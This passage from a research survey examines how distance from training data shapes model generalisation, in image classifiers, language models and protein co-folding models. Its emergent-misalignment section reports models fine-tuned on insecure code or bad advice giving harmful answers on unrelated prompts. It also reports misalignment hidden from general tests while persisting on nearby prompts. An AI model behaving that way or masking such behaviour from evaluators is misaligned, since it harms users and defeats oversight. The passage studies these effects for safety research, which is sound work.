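| Photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes not in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of all classes | 44.3% |

Adding the other styles, with no images from the sketch collection, closed about 43% of the gap between the first and last rows. An experiment that removes every kind of rendition therefore overstates how much the model depended on sketches in particular. Doodles and clip art have a lot in common with sketches, however, so the rule in step 1 should remove them too if the claim being tested is about generalisation to line drawings in general.

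Removing only some of the similar data can give misleading results, as the third row shows. Models trained on sketches of some classes did slightly worse on sketches of other classes than models trained on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learnt to classify any sketch as one of the classes they had been trained on as sketches. When the training sketches instead showed objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. So if a researcher removes sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats, the model may misclassify sketches of dogs partly because it has learnt to associate sketches with cats.

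### Removal experiments on language models

To study grammar, researchers remove every sentence containing a certain construction from the training data, train a language model on the rest, and test whether it still prefers correct uses of the construction to incorrect ones. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) found that models generally did, and concluded that memorisation alone could not explain their success.

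In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for what the models had learnt from instead. For 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that earlier researchers' filters would remove. From the rest, they selected the 60,000 sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) that seemed to contribute most to the model's grammatical preferences. They removed these and retrained from scratch, then did the same with 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency.

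For every phenomenon, removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched ones, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so the effect was specific. The selected sentences shared part of the structure the filters were designed to detect far more often than random sentences did. The models had used closely related constructions to generalise to one they had not seen, much as CLIP could use the sketch of the horse.

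For facts, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, compared a narrow and a broad removal rule in one experiment. They took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text. The question was whether it could answer questions in Persian using facts it had learnt only in English, so they had to keep those facts out of the Persian text. They tested 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, each with five similar-looking answers to choose from:

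| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| No Persian training | – | 26.0% |

The random control kept every sentence that named a subject or an answer. Accuracy with this control was about the same as with the complete text, so losing text does not explain the drop to 32.4%.

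The narrow rule seems to have left much of the evidence in place, since a text can name Einstein in one sentence and Princeton in the next. To check this, Oji and colleagues looked at facts that the model got wrong in English, which were therefore very unlikely to have transferred from it. The model answered 30.1% of these correctly in Persian after the narrow removal and 24.4% after the broad removal. The model with no Persian training scored almost the same as the latter, at 24.1%. A researcher who used only the narrow rule would have greatly overestimated how much knowledge transferred from English.

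Under the broad rule, the training data never include the subject's name in Persian, so the model may fail to recognise it. The researchers tried replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones that included the name, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suggest that the repetitive replacements may have lowered accuracy. Replacement data therefore also need a control.

A filter that is likely to miss similar training examples can be made deliberately too broad. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) did this for two grammatical constructions, even though it would also remove some harmless sentences, and then manually inspected a random sample of the remaining sentences. The filters still removed only 0.22% and 0.067% of the sentences.

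Word matching, by contrast, removes too little. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tested whether contamination explained why a method of selecting training data beat random selection on benchmarks. Removing text that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark item, then selecting the data again and retraining, reduced the advantage from 4.13 to 3.40 percentage points. This result shows that copied wording was not the main source of the advantage. The paper's conclusion that contamination is ruled out is too strong, because the filter misses most semantic duplicates.

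### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Retraining takes a lot of compute. The 2024 study trained about 28 CLIP models, which took some 8,000 hours on A100 GPUs, or nearly 300 hours per model. These models were small by current standards, and nobody outside the leading companies could do the same with the largest models, even if the training data were public.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than retraining from scratch, but it usually tests something different. Removing items from the fine-tuning data cannot undo what the model learnt from similar items in pretraining. This suited Oji and colleagues, who wanted the model to keep its knowledge of English, but it would not have worked for CLIP and sketches. Adding suspected data by fine-tuning can show that such data are able to raise a score, but not that they raised the original model's score.

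Unlearning tries to make a trained model forget part of its training data. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used it to approximate a CLIP model that had never seen the styles in DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, paintings and other images. They trained the model so that a classifier could not tell its features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other images.

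| Test set | Original CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning only | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |

After unlearning, accuracy was 11.7 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on DomainNet's sketches, but only 0.8 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch. If the model had forgotten how to interpret sketches, accuracy should have fallen sharply on both. The model seems to have unlearnt DomainNet's images more than sketches as a style, so unlearning was a poor substitute for retraining here.

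Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a training item had slightly less weight. They compare the item's gradient (the direction in which it pushes the model's weights) with the gradient for the test item, usually after a correction for the shape of the loss function. This requires no retraining, and Dai and colleagues used it to choose their 60,000 sentences. However, the theory assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely do.

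Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence estimates against retraining in *Under the Influence*. They trained language models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical feature or fact. For cases where only the model trained on those sentences succeeded, they checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences highly. On average, the highest-ranked sentences were relevant, but many did not contain the feature or fact itself. Influence estimates can therefore suggest what to remove, but retraining is still needed to confirm the effect.

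The true effect of a single item may also be too small to measure. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small language models from scratch. For 24 of them, they inserted one short passage into a single batch early in training. The models learnt the passage from one exposure and then largely lost it. By the end of training, they could not detect an effect for either of the two fluent passages they tried. Removing one near-copy of a test item may therefore make no difference, even if removing thousands of related items would have a large effect.

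### Making new test images instead

When removing the relevant data is impractical, researchers can try to create test inputs that the training data do not cover. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) did this for image distortions in *LAION-C*. The older benchmark ImageNet-C uses blur, noise and similar effects, which were absent from ImageNet but are common on the web. LAION-C has six stranger distortions, including rebuilding a photograph from tiny pictures, cutting it into bent vertical lines and covering it with geometric shapes.

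The evidence that LAION-C images are OOD for web-trained models is weaker than a removal experiment would provide. The researchers easily found images like those in ImageNet-C by searching LAION, but that shows only that the older benchmark is familiar. Models did worse on LAION-C, but that could also be because its images are harder. The researchers also compared the features of whole image sets using the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when two sets differ more in their average features and in how those features vary. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C as a whole therefore differs more from LAION, but LAION may still contain some images of each kind found in LAION-C. Photo mosaics and glitch art, for instance, were popular long before the benchmark existed.

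Fine-tuning on 336,000 images with the same distortions raised a large model's accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers. The distorted images therefore still contained enough information to recognise the objects, which the model had not already learnt to use fully. On the checkerboard distortion, which changes the brightness of alternate squares, accuracy was already 88.2% before fine-tuning, which could reflect real generalisation or familiarity with similar images.

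The best models matched or outperformed the best human participants on most of the distortions. Whether this counts as generalisation to unfamiliar images depends on how many images with these distortions were in the training data. For models trained on LAION, researchers could test this by training a classifier to recognise each distortion, removing the images it flags from the training data, and retraining the models.

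## Relating a model's behaviour to distance from the training data

A researcher who cannot retrain a model can compare its results on test items at different distances from the training data. This evidence is weaker than that from a removal experiment because, as with CLIP's accuracy on sketches, the nearest items may also be the easiest. But it is much more informative than a single score for the whole test set.

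### What a single score hides

Suppose a researcher labels a test set OOD because it comes from a new source, but a nearest-neighbour search finds that 92% of its items are near the training data and only 8% are far from it. Model A gets 95% of the near items right and 30% of the far ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 30% = 89.8%. That looks like good OOD generalisation, although the model fails on most of the items that are unlike its training data. Model B has the same overall accuracy but hardly gets worse with distance:

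| Model | Near items | Far items | Overall | Overall if half the items were far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 89.8% | 62.5% |
| B | 90% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 88.8% |

Subtracting the OOD score from the in-distribution score doesn't solve the problem. If model A scores 95% on ordinary held-out items, the gap is 5.2 points, which could equally come from a slight decline on every kind of item. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) uses such a gap to compare ways of aligning language models, and labels each dataset as a whole in-distribution or OOD.

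A more useful report sorts the items into distance bands and gives the number of items, the score and a confidence interval for each band. The researcher should fix the encoder, the metric and the cut-offs before seeing the results, for example by setting the cut-offs at percentiles of the distances of held-out items. Choosing cut-offs to fit the errors would be circular, like calling items OOD because models fail on them. If the test set above has 1,000 items, 80 of them are far. Model A's 24 correct answers out of those 80 give a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 41%, which is wide but still narrow enough to show that the model fails on far items.

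Distance can also improve accuracy estimates when the test items are unlabelled. In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) took methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence and added a rule that counts an image as misclassified if its average distance to its 25 nearest training images exceeds the 99th percentile for held-out images. Over 13 tasks, this reduced the estimation error by a median of 27% relative to the best earlier method. The models evidently often misclassified distant images, but not every model does. For model B, the rule would underestimate accuracy by 7 points.

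### Emergent misalignment and distance

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts on other subjects to test models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned.

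A rate like this says nothing about which prompts produced the bad answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether they were the prompts closest to the fine-tuning data. They used six language models and four fine-tuning datasets (insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations), in 12 combinations. The procedure had five steps:

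1. Draw 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Keep those to which a small model, instructed to be evil, gives a clearly harmful answer, so that every prompt leaves room for one. This left 822.
2. Run each prompt through the model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning, and record the activations of a middle layer at the prompt's last token. Do the same for the fine-tuning prompts and average their activations to get a centroid.
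3. Compute the cosine distance between each test prompt and the centroid.
4. Have the fine-tuned model answer the test prompts, and have another model, GPT-5.4, score each answer from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil).
5. Sort the prompts by distance, divide them into equal bins of at most 20, and compute the rank correlation between distance and the average score in each bin. This is −1 if the score always falls as distance rises, and close to 0 if there is no consistent trend.

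The correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 settings. It averaged −0.07 for the same models before the harmful fine-tuning, so the nearer prompts were not already getting worse answers.

This affects how to interpret "broad" misalignment, because the test prompts may all be OOD by subject but still lie at different distances from the training data in the model's own representation, and the misalignment weakens with that distance. A misalignment rate therefore depends on the choice of prompts. Betley and colleagues' original test has only eight questions, one of which is "How do I make a quick buck?". *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice will plausibly answer this question badly without generalising to new subjects.

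A test set of prompts far from the training data can miss misbehaviour that appears only near it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies, such as further fine-tuning on harmless data, hid a model's misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment remained on prompts that resembled the original fine-tuning data.

Other work supports the idea that misalignment spreads unevenly and in partly predictable ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But the relevant distance may depend more on the kind of task than on the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment was usually strongest when the test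 used the same kind of task as the fine-tuning data, such as tutoring or critique, and differed relatively little between subjects.

### How strong the correlation is

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts misalignment. For each setting, Li and colleagues report the layer with the strongest correlation, and the best of many layers will look stronger than a layer chosen in advance. The correlation was negative across many layers, so selecting the strongest layer does not explain why it is negative. Choosing the layer on half the prompts and measuring the correlation on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

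Binning has a larger effect. Averaging over 20 prompts keeps the trend but removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If scores follow a straight line plus independent noise, a correlation of r across individual prompts becomes r/√(r² + (1 − r²)/20) across bins of 20. A correlation of −0.23, with distance accounting for about 5% of the variation between individual prompts, would therefore become −0.73 after binning. The binned result is good evidence of a trend, but it does not show that distance can identify which prompts will get harmful answers.

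The trend might also come from how open-ended the prompts are. An open-ended request, such as one for advice, leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, Li and colleagues found that more open-ended prompts were also closer to the fine-tuning data, so either property could explain the result. For insecure code, they found no strong link between the two properties. Four models fine-tuned on insecure code still had an average correlation of −0.75 on the unfiltered 2,000 prompts, which is the best evidence that open-endedness is not the whole explanation. For the other datasets, comparing near and far prompts that are equally open-ended would help separate the two explanations.

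The scores are imprecise. GPT-5.4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human scores on 200 answers, and a similar correlation with two other language models' scores on 1,000 answers. Random errors would only weaken the trend, but errors that depend on an answer's style could create one if prompts near the training data tend to get answers in that style.

Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance reversed the sign of the correlation for at least one model, the Gemma model fine-tuned on insecure code. Euclidean distance mostly measured the length of that model's activations, which happened to rise with the evilness scores.

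Distance also did not predict the effect of rewording a prompt. Li and colleagues wrote 100 paraphrases of each of the eight original questions, and the correlations between distance and evilness were −0.23, −0.03 and +0.07 in three models. They also fitted a direction in activation space to the fine-tuned models' scores, and it predicted evilness better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.42. But fitting it requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so unlike distance, it cannot be used as a warning before fine-tuning.

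The strongest support for the idea that distance from the training data affects a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. They rewrote bad advice in the training data as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Models trained on the code versions, which are less like the test questions, showed on average 52.5% less misalignment than models trained on the advice versions. Rewriting may also change how explicit the harm is, so distance is not the only possible reason.

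### Personas and shared directions

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment differently. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. These researchers think harmful fine-tuning strengthens the malicious ones, which then affect the model's answers on every subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found internal features related to deception, manipulation and similar traits that grew stronger in fine-tuning. Amplifying a single feature in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting a single feature in a misaligned model brought it back almost to normal.

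*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's activations shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never undergone the fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. These are interventions, so they are better evidence of a mechanism than a correlation with distance would be.

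Li and colleagues raise two objections to the idea that the fine-tuned models had simply adopted an evil persona. First, such models should behave like models instructed to be evil, but the instructed models showed no consistent link between distance and evilness, with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69 in four models. Second, the direction associated with misalignment was not always the same. In the Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model misaligned by medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%.

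These results are evidence against a persona that activates equally on every prompt, and against a single direction shared by all harmful datasets. They don't rule out personas that activate more strongly on prompts that more closely resemble the fine-tuning data. If such personas exist, persona features would explain what fine-tuning changes in the model, and distance would help explain which prompts show the change. Measuring whether these features activate less strongly as distance increases would test this combined explanation directly.

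### Protein structures grouped by similarity to the training data

In drug research, co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule, or ligand, that binds to it. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built the Runs N' Poses benchmark to test how much these predictions depend on similar training examples. It contains 2,600 structures released after 30 September 2021, the training data cutoff for the four main models they tested.

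Most of the structures resembled training structures despite their later release date. Škrinjar and colleagues scored each one from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the closest training structure, multiplying how much of the binding pocket the two share by how closely their ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. About 75% of the ligands scored above 50. In PoseBusters, an older benchmark, 87% of the complexes did, which helps explain why models perform so well on it.

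All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. Later comparisons show the size of the drop most clearly. *Pearl* (2025) reports a success rate of 74.4% for AlphaFold 3 on all of Runs N' Poses. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports 28.9% for AlphaFold 3 and 21.1% for Protenix on 90 ligands with similarity below 20. The 74.4% figure counts the best of five predictions and uses a different definition of success, so the gap between the two AlphaFold 3 figures is only approximate.

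Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that its drug-design system, IsoDDE, more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the least similar group of structures. Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the success rates as 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic Labs has disclosed little about how it trained the system, so outsiders cannot check how far these structures are from IsoDDE's own training data.

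Such an improvement would barely change a model's overall score. In the version of the benchmark described on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, only 76 of 2,073 structures have a similarity below 20. If a model's success rate rose from 23.3% to 50% on those 76 and stayed the same on the rest, its overall score would rise by about one percentage point.

The result depends on how similarity is measured. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions for 489 new ligands that bind to one coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of them correctly, and AlphaFold 3's accuracy had no meaningful relation to a ligand's similarity to the nearest one in the training data. But up to 326 of the same group's earlier molecules for this protein were public before the models' training cutoff,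 so the test often paired an unfamiliar ligand with a familiar binding pocket. The similarity score in Runs N' Poses covers both ligand and pocket, but it requires the ligand's true position, so nobody can compute it for an unknown structure.

### Separating distance from difficulty

Accuracy can fall with distance from the training data just because the far items are harder. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy items and 50% of hard items right at any distance. If 80% of near items are easy but only 20% of far items are, its accuracy is 86% on the near items and 59% on the far ones. Four controls can help to separate the effect of distance from the effect of difficulty.

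The first is to compare near and far items of equal difficulty. In this example, the gap would disappear. Difficulty has to be measured independently of the tested model's errors, for example by the number of steps in a problem or the size of an object in a photograph. Matching controls only for the properties that the researcher measured.

A human baseline can reveal difficulty that no simple measure captures. If people do equally well on the near and far items, the far ones are probably not harder in general. But people have had training too. For example, CLIP was much less accurate than humans on handwritten digits, which are familiar to anyone who has been to school. In specialised fields, the baseline must also come from experts. Škrinjar and colleagues expect that an experienced computational chemist could predict even the dissimilar structures well, but they did not measure this.

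A more direct test is to compare the model with a reference model trained on other items from the distant region, but not on copies of the test items. The two models should have the same architecture and training recipe. Suppose both get 95% of near items right, but on distant items the tested model gets 30% and the reference model gets 85%. The distant items are then somewhat harder even for a model trained on that region, which accounts for about 10 points of the tested model's 65-point gap. The remaining 55 points come from the missing data. If the reference model also scored 30% on the distant items, the missing data would not explain the failure. In a test of this kind, fine-tuning on the distortions in LAION-C greatly raised accuracy on some of them.

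Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, one of the four protein models, allows an approximate version of this control without retraining. Its training data extend to June 2023 and include more than 25,000 additional entries. When Škrinjar and colleagues recalculated each structure's similarity to the training data for the longer period, more structures counted as similar. At a given level of similarity, however, Boltz-2 was not discernibly more accurate than Boltz-1. To use the pair as a difficulty control, a researcher would select structures that are distant from Boltz-1's training data but near Boltz-2's, and check whether Boltz-2 succeeds on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison would be less clean than retraining.

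The last control is a method that does not learn from the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based docking program the true shape of each protein and let it place the ligand. It did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training data, so they conclude that the dissimilar structures are not physically harder. This conclusion applies only to placing the ligand, and the co-folding models also had to predict the protein's shape. The docking program did worse on dissimilar structures when given AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins instead of the true ones. Those shapes may be harder to predict for reasons other than their distance from the training data.

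### Successes far away and failures nearby

Even with these controls, distance does not determine whether a model succeeds on a single item. A model can succeed on a distant item because it has learnt a rule that still applies there. For example, if a model trained to add three-digit numbers also adds 20-digit numbers correctly, it has probably learnt to carry digits. One correct answer could be a lucky guess, so evidence that the model has learnt a rule has to come from many distant items. The researcher should also check that these items are distant in the respect that matters, since the model might instead be using a similarity to the training data that the chosen metric ignores.

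Such a rule can apply to fewer inputs than it appears to. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, AlphaFold 3 often placed ligands correctly while getting the protein wrong. It predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop of the protein had moved to an open position. Kim and colleagues suggest that co-folding models learn typical patterns of interaction rather than the physics behind them. Those patterns carry over to new ligands in a known pocket, but may not to a new pocket.

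Conversely, a model can fail on an input close to the training data because the input is hard for any method. Kim and colleagues compare two ligands that resemble the training data to a similar degree. All the methods, including physics-based docking, succeeded on the small, rigid ligand and failed on the larger, more flexible one.

Similarity to the training data can even cause a model to fail. Škrinjar and colleagues describe cases where a small chemical change alters how a ligand binds, but the models confidently predict the position found in the training data. On structures with high similarity, copying the ligand's position from the closest training structure worked almost as well as AlphaFold 3 when they judged only the ligand's position. A model that copies will succeed on most inputs near the training data and fail on those where a small difference changes the answer.

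Other signals can predict errors better than distance from the training data. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) measured how closely 25 predictions from the same model agreed for each structure. This agreement separated correct from incorrect top predictions with an average AUROC of 0.866, better than any of three measures of similarity to the training data. In three examples they chose as illustrations, the structure that AlphaFold 3 always got right was the least similar to its training data, and the one it always got wrong was the most similar.
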